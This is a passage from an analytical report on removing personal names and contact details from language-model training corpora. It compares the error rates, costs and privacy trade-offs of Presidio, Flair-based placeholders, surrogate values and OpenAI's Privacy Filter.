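Phone numbers were the hardest type on the list to detect. With its default settings, Presidio identified only 55% to 60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, because people write them in so many formats. The builders added their own patterns and raised the figure to 85%, which still left about one in seven of these texts undetected. These percentages don't measure false alarms, which were already common among the phone matches in peS2o, and broader patterns usually match more strings that only look like phone numbers.

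Other developers have set the same limit on what they remove. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) describe ELMOD, a German and English model with 2.7 billion parameters that is small enough for a phone, in *From Data to Device*. They used Presidio to replace email addresses, phone numbers, IBANs and credit card numbers with labels in all the training text, including the code. They say they chose these four because regular expressions detect them reliably, but the Common Corpus figures suggest that this is doubtful for phone numbers. They also believe they are the first to describe such a step in a full training pipeline, but Dolma's developers did so in 2024.

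A comment in the code of Equalify, a tool for course materials hosted by the University of Illinois Chicago, explains the omission of names more directly than either corpus paper does. Equalify runs Presidio with the detectors for names, dates and places switched off because they "frequently misidentify technical terms, company names, and job titles". Course materials are closer to scholarly papers than web pages are, and the same complaint would apply to "Bayes" and "Student".

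### Deletion, placeholders and surrogates

Another difference is that ELMOD replaces the details it finds with placeholders, while Common Corpus uses surrogates, which its builders describe as "fictitious but realistic values". The choice matters most when the detector misses something. For example, it might take "May" for a month and miss May Torres in the sentence "Omar Rahimi and May Torres coded the diaries (omar@uni.edu)".

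| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion | and May Torres coded the diaries. |
| Placeholders | `<PERSON>` and May Torres coded the diaries (`<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`). |
| Surrogates | Paul Denby and May Torres coded the diaries (p.denby@stonefield.example). |
| Surrogate for the address only, as in Common Corpus | Omar Rahimi and May Torres coded the diaries (p.denby@stonefield.example). |

Deletion breaks the grammar and hides the fact that two people did the coding. Placeholders preserve sentence structure, but a model trained on many such sentences will learn to expect labels where people write names. Langlais and colleagues avoided both because changing the format of personal details could weaken a model's grasp of the text or its ability to handle text with real details in it. They give this reason without experimental evidence. The nearest experiment, reported in the Dolma paper, showed no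 difference between masking and deletion but did not include surrogates.

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) compared placeholders with surrogates on about 1,100 questions that users might put to a chatbot. It measured how close each altered question stayed to the original using BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their representations inside a neural network. Surrogates scored 94.85% and placeholders 81.59%. Some of this gap comes from the measure itself, since an invented name will resemble a real name more than a bracketed label does. Jathanna also didn't train a model on either version, so the results give little evidence of what a corpus builder would gain.

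*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* also mentions a privacy argument for surrogates, usually called "hiding in plain sight". In the second row of the table, May Torres is obviously a real name because it is the only one left. In the third row, a reader can't tell which of the two names is real. If a text contains 1,000 names and the detector finds 800, placeholders leave 200 names, all of them real. Surrogates leave 1,000 names, of which 200 are real, so a reader who picks one at random has an 80% chance of being wrong.

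The argument works well for a single document that somebody reads, but it is weaker for a training corpus. If the software misses a researcher's name in fifty papers, that name appears fifty times beside the same laboratory and topic, while the invented names change from paper to paper. A model learns mostly from repetition, so it should pick up the real name more easily than any of the invented ones. To prevent this, the software would have to give each person the same false name throughout the corpus, but that name would then become a pseudonym linked to all the same details.

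Placeholders can help an attacker guess the original values. Jathanna asked a language model to recover them from 100 altered questions, and it recovered 1.53% of the values from the placeholder versions and none from the surrogate versions. He suggests that the labels show the attacker where to guess. The difference is small, and the test did not cover values that the software had missed.

Surrogates do more damage than placeholders when the detector is wrong. A reader can see that something is missing from "`<PERSON>` factor", but "Denby factor" looks like a statistical method. If a phone pattern matches part of an ethics approval number, as one did in peS2o, a surrogate produces a false approval number that looks genuine. The last row of the table gives a real person, Omar Rahimi, an invented address. A model that memorised the line would output the wrong address for him, which protects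 him, but a realistic invented address or phone number may belong to somebody else.

### The same false name every time

Surrogates keep a text coherent only if each person keeps the same false name. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built this rule into CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing the smaller datasets that developers use after the main training run. Presidio and spaCy find personal details, including names, and a program called Faker generates the replacements. The library always gives the same string the same replacement within one sample. It discards the pairs before the next sample so that nobody can use a false name to link the two. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that a label such as [PERSON] corrupts a document's structure and makes it less suitable for generating questions and answers.

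The rule would not work as well on papers. CuratorKIT matches strings rather than people, so "Brown" in a citation and "Brown, S." in the reference list could get unrelated false names, and the citation would no longer match the reference. The library can also split PDFs into chunks, which are 512 tokens long in one example. If each chunk counts as a sample, Jane Young would have one false name in the introduction and another in the acknowledgements. Because the false names change between samples, papers that cite Brown and Petrova (2019) would each credit the study to different people, so a model could not learn that they rely on the same work.

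### Tests of Presidio on names

In a résumé test that Yashwant and colleagues published in November 2026, Presidio with a few added patterns caught all 900 personal details, including the referees' names that patterns alone had missed. It also kept all 600 skills, employers and other terms that it was supposed to leave alone.

The result is weaker evidence about name detection than it seems. The software had the résumé owner's name in advance, so the NER model's task was to find the referees. The researchers had drawn all 100 referees' names from a list of five, and each name appeared in the same place on a page with the same layout. They warn that the 100% applies only to this set, and that the small pool does not test rare names, initials or names that are also ordinary words.

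They also had to cut every name at the first line break, because spaCy sometimes continued a person's name into the address on the next line. That works on tidy résumés, but in text from a paper's PDF, "Omar" can end one line and "Rahimi1" begin the next, so the same fix would hide the first name and leave the surname.

The tutoring transcripts in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* are a harder test. They come from 1,000 online mathematics lessons that the tutoring company had already cleaned with Presidio and its own rules. The researchers never saw the original text, so they had a language model read the messages in context to judge each redaction and look for personal details the company had missed. Three researchers checked the output for 100 lessons and revised the model's instructions until it fixed at least 95% of the errors they had flagged.

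The audit found wrong redactions in about two thirds of the redacted messages. It also found 159 names that the company's system had missed. The corrected transcripts, which the researchers call MathEd-PII, contain 1,424 names, so the system had caught about 89% of them. The true figure may be lower, because the model that did the audit could have missed names too.

Small changes in the text decided whether Presidio found a name. In examples the researchers wrote based on its failures, it finds the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "Hi Alex," with a comma but not in "Hi Alex" without one. It finds "Lam" in "i am Lam" but misses it in "I am Lam". Papers mostly capitalise names correctly, which should help, but a detector this sensitive to commas is likely to have trouble with a byline that has lost its commas and picked up stray numbers.

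The researchers then filled every gap with an invented detail and ran Presidio, with its large spaCy model and a few custom patterns, over the completed transcripts. It had a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.25. Most of the false alarms were numbers. Presidio marked 3,386 stretches of mathematics and other text as dates, although only three real dates needed hiding. Someone removing only names could switch off the date detector. For names, Presidio raised 330 false alarms at a precision of 0.775, which implies it found about 1,140 of 1,422 names, a recall of 0.80. Some of the false alarms were characters in word problems, such as an Alex who has five apples.

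Presidio is therefore much better at finding names in these lessons than its overall scores suggest. It also did better on them than on the web pages in C4, where 52% of the items it marked as names were correct. Its main weakness is still recall. Large language models with instructions tailored to mathematics lessons made far fewer false alarms, but their overall recall was about the same. All these tests used short, informal or synthetic text, so rates for papers could be better or worse.

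### The cost of finding names in forty million papers

Trained detectors were too slow for Dolma's builders, but scholarly papers take up much less space than the web, and the timings from the résumé test allow a rough estimate. Yashwant and colleagues measured the median time per résumé, which had 523 characters on average, on one developer's workstation without a graphics processor. The estimate assumes that:

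- the corpus has 40 million papers of 25,000 characters each, or about 4,000 words;
- the time grows in proportion to the length of the text;
- each running copy of the software occupies one processor;
- an hour on one processor costs five US cents, a plausible cloud price.

One paper is then as long as 48 résumés, and the table below gives the totals. The machine in the fourth column has 192 processors, as in the Dolma calculation.

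| Method | Time per résumé | Time per paper | 40 million papers on 192 processors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 0.20 ms | 0.01 s | about half an hour | $5 |
| Patterns and spaCy's name tagger | 13.48 ms | 0.64 s | 37 hours | $360 |
| Full Presidio | 37.59 ms | 1.8 s | 4.3 days | $1,000 |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. If spaCy spreads its work over more than one processor, the true processor time is higher. Long papers probably take less processor time per character than short résumés, because the software starts up only once per document, and Presidio can also process texts in batches. A larger neural tagger would be slower on ordinary processors.

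Even ten times the estimate would be small compared with the rest of the work. At 120 pages a second, GROBID would take about 39 days on one ordinary server to turn the same papers from PDF into text, assuming ten pages each. Web text would take much more processing. By the same calculation, running spaCy's tagger on the 200 terabytes of raw text behind Dolma would take 1.4 million processor-hours, or about 310 days on the 192-processor machine.

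For builders who already use Presidio, detecting names adds even less computation. By default, Presidio runs the spaCy model on every text, whichever types of detail the builder requests. Yashwant and colleagues found that asking for names alone, with patterns for everything else, saved only about 20% of the processing time, because the model accounts for most of it. If Langlais and colleagues kept that setup, spaCy labelled names throughout the English part of Common Corpus, and the pipeline discarded the labels.

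The errors are a bigger problem. If Presidio did as well on papers as on the tutoring transcripts, it would miss 20 names in a paper containing 100 and wrongly remove about 23 other words or phrases.

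## A pretraining corpus with every recognised name replaced

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, accepted such errors. They ran a name tagger over whole training corpora of 2.5 to 20 billion tokens, replaced every name it recognised and trained models from scratch on the result. Their aim was reliability, not privacy. An ordinary model learns facts about people and places during training, and it may answer from those facts even when a document it has been given contradicts them. The researchers wanted a model that learns few such facts and has to rely on the document.

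The smallest of their corpora combines English Wikipedia with news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The larger ones are samples of 10 and 20 billion tokens from a public mixture of web pages, Wikipedia, books and news. None consists of scholarly papers, and even the largest is less than half the size of peS2o.

### The tagger and the placeholders

The tagger comes from Flair, an open-source library that *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) lists with spaCy among the usual tools for scrubbing training text. The tagger is built on XLM-R, a language model trained on web text in 100 languages. Flair's developers then trained it on OntoNotes, a collection of hand-labelled text with 18 classes of entity. Cohen and colleagues cite an F1 of 90.0% for the tagger, and Flair's page gives 90.93%. Both figures are for OntoNotes text and cover all 18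 classes together.

The tagger processes each sentence together with 64 word pieces on either side, a method described in *FLERT* (Schweter and Akbik, 2020). In that paper's tests on English news, the extra context raised F1 for people's names by about 1.2 points. It should help the tagger recognise "Young" as a name when the sentence before mentions Jane Young, but 64 word pieces seldom reach from the middle of a paper back to its byline.

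Cohen and colleagues replaced 11 of the 18 classes, including people, organisations, places, nationalities, products and titles of works. They kept dates, quantities and other numbers because the text would be hard to follow without them. In the fictional paper about night shifts, this would hide Northmoor University and Harrow Bay Hospital as well as the people, removing some indirect identifiers that the Common Corpus pipeline leaves in place. But no class covers email addresses, so the contact line would need a separate pattern.

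Each placeholder combines the type of entity with an identifier, as in PERSON184. The sentence "Ada Flynn kept a diary at Harrow Bay Hospital" might become

`PERSON184 kept a diary at ORG27`

Every "Ada Flynn" in one paper becomes PERSON184, but in the next document PERSON184 refers to somebody else. The model therefore cannot combine facts about one person from many documents, which is how it would normally learn them.

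Like CuratorKIT, the software matches strings rather than people. Cohen and colleagues note, for example, that "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" get different placeholders. Such variants are common. In the court cases that Pilán and colleagues labelled, annotators made 1,741 links between differently worded mentions of the same person, such as "Janice Williams-Johnston" and "Williams". Giving one person two placeholders doesn't harm privacy, but it makes the text harder to follow.

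Reference lists might cause another problem. The study's appendix describes a pool of 100 identifiers, kept small so that each one occurs often enough in training for the model to treat it as a neutral label. If a paper cites more than 100 people, the software would have to give some of them the same identifier.

### The names that stayed in

To estimate recall, the researchers read 50 random documents from the corpus and counted the entities the tagger missed. They put recall at about 87%, so roughly one mention in eight stayed in the training text. The figure covers all the entity types they replaced, and recall for people alone could be higher or lower.

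Results could also differ for papers, because the tagger learned from general text, which is much closer to an encyclopedia or a news article than to a byline. Training on the right material helps. Smirnova and Mayr (2023), in *Embedding Models for Supervised Automatic Extraction and Classification of Named Entities*, trained Flair taggers on the acknowledgements of scientific papers and got an F1 above 0.9 for individuals, although overall accuracy across six entity types was only 0.79. Acknowledgements are written in sentences, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a tagger would handle bylines or reference lists.

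Cohen and colleagues say that the entities left in the text are more likely to be rare, and they suppose that these account for only a small part of what a model could learn about named entities. This suits their aim, because if the tagger catches "Paris" and "Barack Obama" nearly every time, the model loses most of the facts that people ask about, and a few facts about obscure people make little difference.

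The famous people whose names the tagger catches gain the least privacy from removal, since anyone can look them up. The people it misses are more often private individuals, and a rare name also identifies its owner better. A surname that only one family uses is close to an ID number. Removing other names may also put these people at more risk. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that removing some personal information from the training data can lead a model to memorise other personal information that remains.

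A privacy filter would ideally keep the names of public figures and remove everyone else's, the opposite of what this tagger does. Park, Han and colleagues (2021) come close to this in principle in *KLUE*, a set of language tests for Korean, because their definition of personal information excludes the names of public figures. To protect privacy, they also replaced personal information in the corpus they used to pretrain their own models, and saw minimal loss on their tests.

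Removing all the names would still leave descriptions that identify people, such as "the only midwife on the island" or, in an example from Cohen and colleagues, the 44th president of the world's most powerful country. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, had a language model read anonymised versions of court cases and invented online posts and infer details about each person mentioned. Even where a tool had masked more than 90% of the marked details, the share that the model could no longer infer fell as low as 33%.

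### The chance that a name survives somewhere

A recall of 87% per mention protects fewer than 87% of people, because a single missed mention reveals a person's name and most people who are important to a document appear in it several times.

Suppose the tagger catches each mention with probability 0.87, and that its mistakes are independent, so missing one mention tells nothing about the next. A name that appears n times disappears completely with probability 0.87ⁿ and survives somewhere with probability

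1 − 0.87ⁿ.

For five mentions this is 1 − 0.87⁵ = 1 − 0.498, or about 50%.

Suppose instead that the mistakes are fully correlated, so that the tagger catches either every mention of a name or none. Then 13% of names survive, however many times each is mentioned.

The truth is between these two and depends on the name. Some names are easy for a tagger to find wherever they appear, while others are hard everywhere, perhaps because the tagger never saw anything like them in training or because they are also ordinary words. Context also matters, so a tagger that finds "Osei" in "Dr Osei recruited the nurses" may miss it in a list of initials and surnames. *Enhancing Label Consistency on Document-level Named Entity Recognition* (2022) argues that taggers label more consistently when they use the context of the whole document, but 64 word pieces on either side is much less than a whole document.

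Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of names are easy, with 98% of their mentions caught, and 20% are hard, with 43% caught. The average is still 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.43 = 0.87. The table gives the share of names that remain somewhere in the document.

| Mentions of the name | Independent errors | Easy and hard names | Fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 24% | 19% | 13% |
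| 5 | 50% | 27% | 13% |
| 10 | 75% | 35% | 13% |
| 20 | 94% | 47% | 13% |

The average in the third column combines very different survival rates. With five mentions, an easy name survives about 10% of the time and a hard one about 99%. This pipeline gives almost no protection to a person with a hard name, which can't be seen from the corpus-wide recall of 87%.

A tagger for reports of drug side effects is a real example with the same recall. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) trained it to find names in reports that patients and doctors had sent to the United Kingdom's Yellow Card scheme. It caught 155 of the 179 parts of names in the test set, or 87%. Of the 71 reports that contained a name, 13 (18%) still had at least part of one. If the errors had been independent, with about 2.5 parts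 of names per report, the figure could have been as high as 30%, so the errors were correlated.

A reviewer judged that one of these leaks would identify somebody directly, two would do so in combination with other details, and the other ten would probably identify nobody. Many of the misses were short strings such as initials. Recall was 75% for short strings and 94% for those longer than three characters. Meldau and colleagues had trained their tagger partly on reports of the same kind, an advantage the Flair tagger did not have with web pages.

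Results on court cases look better still. Pilán and colleagues ran a general tagger, also trained on OntoNotes, over their test set, and it hid every mention of 94% of the direct identifiers. This was partly luck, because the tagger removed case numbers only by labelling them as plain numbers, a category that Cohen and colleagues leave in the text. Judgments also tend to name an applicant once or twice and then write "the applicant", whereas a paper that discusses Brown and Petrova's study will repeat their surnames throughout.

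A second pass over each document would remove many of the names the tagger missed. The software could search the document for every string tagged as a person at least once and replace the other copies too. A name would then remain only if the tagger missed every mention. At a 13% miss rate, the chance of that for a name mentioned five times is 0.13⁵, or about 4 in 100,000, if the errors are independent. If the errors are fully correlated, it is still 13%, so the second pass would not help with names the tagger consistently misses. The second pass would also spread false positives. If the tagger marked "Young" once as a surname, the second pass would replace it in "Young nurses recovered faster", so searching only for full names would be safer.

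A missed name does not always expose anybody. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* treats the risk as the product of three probabilities: that a name leaks, that an attacker recognises it as real, and that the attacker can get the text. The last two can be close to zero in a hospital's secure database where surrogates replace the other names. They are close to one in a public training corpus with placeholders, because anybody can download the text and every remaining name is real.

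### What the models lost and gained

Removing names takes information away from a model, as Cohen and colleagues intended. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *PrivacyMind*, make this loss a formal argument against masking. Masking turns many different sentences into the same sentence, so a model can learn the masked text perfectly without learning anything about the details behind the masks.

The researchers trained pairs of models with the same architecture, number of training tokens and settings. One model in each pair learned from the original text and the other from the text with placeholders. Because the corpora were small, the researchers also trained every model further on examples of each test. The table gives the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The FEVER figures are F1 scores and the others are accuracy, all in percent.

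| Test | Task | Original text | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book | Complete a factual statement from memory | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD, closed-book | Answer a question from memory | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| LAMA | The same, with a relevant text supplied | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD | The same, with the passage supplied | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions | Answer a question from a supplied text | 25.9 | 30.6 |
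| FEVER | Check a claim against evidence | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| HaluBench | Spot an answer that the evidence does not support | 70.4 | 80.3 |

The model trained with placeholders could answer almost nothing without a text to read, but it beat its counterpart on every test when given one. The pattern held for all five model sizes at 2.5 billion tokens, with gains of 6.5 to 9.4 points on FEVER. On HaluBench, the gains ranged from 2.7 points for the smallest model to almost 11 for one with a billion parameters.

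The likely reason is that a placeholder has no meaning outside its document. A model that reads "PERSON442 was born in GPE861" thousands of times, with different people and places behind the labels, can predict well only by using what the rest of the text says about them. Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was higher for the model trained on placeholders (2.14 against 0.82 at 10 billion tokens) because it could no longer finish "Barack Obama was born in" from memory.

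The researchers tested whether other ways of disturbing the text would work as well as placeholders. They trained models on text with random tokens masked, with stretches of text corrupted, or with each name swapped for a random name of the same type. On Natural Questions with retrieved Wikipedia passages, these models scored between 36.9% and 38.1%, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary model and 44.9% for the one trained with placeholders. The swapped names resemble the surrogates in Common Corpus, whose builders had no experiment to support their choice. In this test, a crude form of surrogate did not harm the model's reading of the passages, but it gave little of the placeholders' benefit.

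Part of the gain may come from easier answers, because each placeholder is a single token. A model that has to name a person can copy that token from the passage, while an ordinary model has to produce a name several tokens long. This could help on SQuAD and Natural Questions, but it can't explain the gain on FEVER, which was among the largest, because the answer there is only a verdict on the claim.

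The experiments were small. Dolma has 150 times as many tokens as the study's largest corpus, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the effects might differ in corpora of trillions of tokens. They also warn that their models would do worse than ordinary ones when no good document is available. This is a serious drawback for builders of scholarly corpora, because a model trained this way could not identify who proposed a theory or which instrument a laboratory is known for.

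### How far the closed-book scores show privacy

The closed-book collapse is only limited evidence of a privacy benefit, because the test suits the researchers' question better than the privacy one. The questions in LAMA and SQuAD are mostly about things that Wikipedia covers, so they do not measure what the model learned about the rare names that the tagger missed. The study's standard procedure also replaces names in the questions, so a question about Barack Obama's birthplace becomes one about PERSON74's birthplace, which no model could answer, whatever it had memorised.

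One row in the study's tables gives a closed-book score of 2.9% both for a model that received questions with the real names and for the model that received placeholders. If the researchers measured the real-name score separately, it is much stronger evidence that the facts are gone, but two separate measurements would rarely agree to the decimal place. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the entity a model was processing from its internal states. The classifier was right 78.4% of the time for the ordinary model and 52.1% for the one with placeholders, so some information about identity remained.

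In a further experiment relevant to removing names for privacy, the researchers replaced only some of the names the tagger had recognised. Closed-book accuracy fell from 34.1% with none replaced to 20.9% with half, 9.0% with three quarters and 2.9% with all of them. At a recall of 87%, these replacements leave about 57%, 35% and 13% of name mentions in the text. Partial cleaning helps, but a tagger with poor recall leaves a good deal for the model to learn.

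In the other experiment, a model that had already learned from the original text received further training on text with placeholders. Its closed-book accuracy dropped only from 34.1% to 28.5%. Cleaning the corpus for the next round of training does little about the names that the model has already learned.

### Replacing names at use as well

A model trained on placeholders works best when its input also contains them. Cohen and colleagues run the same tagger over each question and any accompanying documents, pass the result to the model, and restore the real names in its answer. Every application therefore needs the tagger and a table that links placeholders to names.

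The tagger makes mistakes here too. In one printed example, the question asks whether the actor who played Jack in *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles. The tagger replaced the city but left "Jack" and "Titanic" in the question, and it changed "Jack Dawson" to PERSON286 in the evidence, so the question and evidence had no shared label for the character. The model still answered correctly.

The researchers also tested the model on ordinary text. Its FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, and four other scores rose or fell by less than two points, so they conclude that the model handles real names well. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The HaluBench score with placeholders is 54.7, lower than for any model in the main comparison, and the score on a test of everyday knowledge is 69.2, while no model in the main results scored above 48.3. The set-up must have been different,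 and the researchers don't report an ordinary model's scores for comparison.

Ordinary models tend to do worse when text contains placeholders. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, ran five of them on eleven tests with numbered placeholders. Average scores fell by between 2.3 and 6.9 points, with the best models losing most. On RGB, a test of answering from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini fell from 0.80 to 0.32. Cohen and colleagues saw gains on the same kind of task, so whether placeholders help or hurt seems to depend on what a model was trained on. Telling the models that the text was anonymised made no difference, but numbering the placeholders helped. On a reasoning test called MuSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with plain category labels and 0.52 with blanks.

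TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, was the only test on which most of the models improved. Deußer and colleagues suggest that real names trigger false associations from training, which is close to the reasoning behind the knowledgeless models. But placeholders can also make a question impossible to answer. After the tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about solar eclipses, the model picked the wrong answer.

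A corpus builder who replaces names for privacy usually cannot control what users later type into the model. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on medical and legal text with and without the personal details. General measures of quality differed little. But some tasks required the model to use details supplied by the user or a retrieved document, such as editing a letter with names in it. On these tasks, the model trained on the original text always wrote a usable answer. The model trained on scrubbed text did so in only 64.3% of medical cases, and in the rest it put placeholders where the names should have been.

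## OpenAI's Privacy Filter and its error rates

The Flair tagger that Cohen and colleagues used marks every person it recognises, famous or obscure. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a detector designed to mark private people's details and leave public information alone. Because the model is open-weight, anyone can download it, run it on their own computer and train it further. OpenAI (2025) had already described a tool of the same name that masks personal information in training data, and the company lists preparing training corpora among the uses of the released version.

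### How a text generator became a labeller

A model that generates text predicts each token from the ones before it. OpenAI first trained a small model of this kind, similar in design to its gpt-oss models, and then turned it into a labeller:

1. The developers replaced its output layer, which scored every possible next token, with one that scores 33 labels.
2. They let the model use the tokens on both sides of the one it is labelling, so that it can see the verb after "Young" in "Young checked the Bayes factor".
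3. They trained it on labelled text, some of it public and some synthetic. Where the public text had no labels, a model from the GPT-5 family supplied them.

Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for any one token. Most of the parameters belong to small networks called experts, and the model sends each token through four of the 128 experts.

This makes it fast for its size. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, measured its speed at about one second per 512 tokens on a computer without a graphics processor. At that speed, a paper of 25,000 characters takes about 12 seconds, compared with the 1.8 seconds estimated above for Presidio. Forty million papers would take one such computer about 15 years, or a thousand of them about six days. Graphics processors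 would be much faster.

The model accepts up to 128,000 tokens, so papers don't have to be split. But each of its eight layers lets a token draw only on the 128 tokens on either side. Information can therefore travel at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens, so a byline cannot help the model recognise a surname in the middle of a long paper. When OpenAI tested details that depended on an earlier definition, recall fell as the distance between the two grew.

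### Eight categories and 33 labels

Privacy Filter looks for people, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, URLs, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It uses the B, I and O labels of an ordinary tagger and adds E for the last token of a span and S for a span of one token. Each category has its own B, I, E and S, and all eight share one O:

8 × 4 + 1 = 33.

If each word and the email address count as one token, a labelled sentence looks like this:

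`Write/O to/O Jane/B-person Young/E-person at/O jane@uni.edu/S-email`

The real model splits the address into several tokens, which would get a B, some I's and an E.

The model gives every token a probability for each label, and the likeliest labels for two neighbouring tokens may not fit together. Suppose it produces these probabilities for "Jane Young":

| Label | Jane | Young |
|---|---|---|
| B-person | 0.60 | 0 |
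| E-person | 0 | 0.45 |
| S-person | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| O | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Taking the likeliest label for each word gives B and then O, a name that starts and never ends. Viterbi decoding instead finds the best sequence among the valid ones, in which a B always leads to an E. Here the best three are:

- B, E: 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27
- S, O: 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15
- O, O: 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

The decoder therefore marks "Jane Young" as one name. Ten tokens have 33¹⁰ possible label sequences, about 1.5 quadrillion, so checking them all is impractical. The Viterbi method goes through the tokens in order and, for each of the 33 labels, keeps only the best sequence so far that ends in that label.

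OpenAI's decoder also has six settings that raise or lower the score for moves such as starting a span or staying outside one. Suppose "Young" at the start of a sentence scores 0.6 for O (outside any span) and 0.4 for S-person (a single-token name). By default the decoder doesn't mark it as a name, but if a user doubles the score for starting a span, S-person rises to 0.8 and the decoder does. This change catches more surnames but also mistakenly marks "Young" in more phrases like "Young nurses". Presidio with a spaCy model has no such settings for names.

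### Private people and published authors

OpenAI defines its category for people as the names of private persons, including usernames that identify somebody. The email category covers addresses that people use for personal communication or that identify a private person. But OpenAI doesn't define "private person" in the model card, and the released model has no label for public people, so it should tag their names as O (outside any category).

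OpenAI has trained an internal version of Privacy Filter with separate labels for private and public details. OpenAI gives the address of an official state residence as an example of a public detail. The 2025 brochure contrasts an official business address with a private individual's contact details. These examples are about addresses, so they don't show whether a paper's author counts as a public person.

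There are good arguments both ways. Jane Young published her name and address deliberately, so both are public. But she isn't a public figure, and her address identifies her.

OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter includes an example work email about a product launch, in which the filter masks both people's names, the sender's email address and phone number, a project file number and the launch date. The launch date doesn't identify a private person, so by OpenAI's own definition the filter should have left it in. A filter this cautious would probably also mask the contact line of a paper.

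OpenAI's Privacy Filter can learn the names of famous scientists from its training text, so it may leave a Nobel laureate's name in a byline and mask a doctoral student's. That would protect the people with the most to lose, but only well-known researchers would get credit in the resulting corpus.

People don't agree on such cases either. In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to redact passages from documents such as court forms, medical records and bank statements. They masked 89.4% of the details that the researchers considered sensitive in any context, and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone. They masked only 47.7% of the details whose sensitivity depends on the context. Some people masked nearly all of these details and others hardly any.

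A user can't change the filter's policy with an instruction, because the categories are fixed during training. Corpus builders who want to remove or keep every author would have to label some papers by their own rule and train the filter further on them.

### Scores from OpenAI and from outside

OpenAI's main figures come from PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic dataset in six languages that the team did not train on. The first row below shows the results after the team used fixed rules to remove some obviously wrong labels. Precision, recall and the first F1 are calculated over tokens, and the last column is calculated over whole spans.

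| Labels | Precision | Recall | F1, tokens | F1, spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the rules | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.926 |
| After further correction | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.942 |

For the second row, the team had another model, GPT-5.4, review the details that Privacy Filter had marked but the dataset had not. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of these as real details with missing labels, and the team left them out of the scoring. Human reviewers checked 100 of GPT-5.4's decisions and agreed with all of them. The team also had GPT-5.4 review the labeled details that the filter had missed, but reviewers agreed with it only 85% of the time, so the team kept those labels. The correction therefore removed false alarms but not misses, which mostly raised precision.

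Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model without further training on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. The table gives his scores for nine of them, with Presidio's F1 for comparison. A mark counted as correct only if it started and ended at exactly the right characters.

| Benchmark | Text | Precision | Recall | F1 | Presidio F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | Synthetic, general | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.431 |
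| Nemotron | Synthetic, general | 0.464 | 0.704 | 0.559 | 0.438 |
| Kiji, English | Customer support | 0.462 | 0.841 | 0.596 | 0.430 |
| Kiji, Spanish | Customer support | 0.538 | 0.805 | 0.645 | 0.366 |
| Gretel, English | Financial documents | 0.638 | 0.490 | 0.554 | 0.388 |
| SPY, medical | Consultations | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 | 0.273 |
| SPY, legal | Legal questions | 0.314 | 0.814 | 0.453 | 0.285 |
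| CoNLL-2003, English | News | 0.608 | 0.534 | 0.569 | 0.391 |
| MultiCoNER, English | Encyclopedia and news text | 0.677 | 0.281 | 0.397 | 0.497 |

Privacy Filter scored higher than Presidio on every set except the last, but only its AI4Privacy score comes close to OpenAI's. On five of the seven sets that are about personal details, it found 70% to 84% of the details, and 31% to 54% of its marks were correct. At the rates for English customer support, a text with 100 personal details would lose 84 of them and about 98 other words or phrases. Uppala advises users to expect 40% to 55% of marks to be wrong outside finance, but his table implies 46% to 69% for these five sets.

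Financial documents were the exception among the datasets about personal details. The filter did well on formatted items such as account numbers, but it missed details in running prose, such as employers' names. Some of these misses may be deliberate, since OpenAI gave the filter no category for employers.

### Comparison with other detectors

*GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) presents a smaller detector with 0.3 billion parameters. Users type in the categories to look for, such as "person" or "email", so a new category doesn't necessarily require more training. The developers trained it on 4,910 synthetic texts and tested it on 200 documents from SPY, where its average F1 was 0.471, compared with 0.373 for Privacy Filter. The two had similar recall (0.70 and 0.66), and most of the difference was in precision (0.35 and 0.26). GLiNER2-PII's main weakness is marking ordinary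 nouns, organisations and products as people, which would be a problem with terms like "Bayes factor". The developers chose this benchmark themselves, so an outside test could be less favourable.

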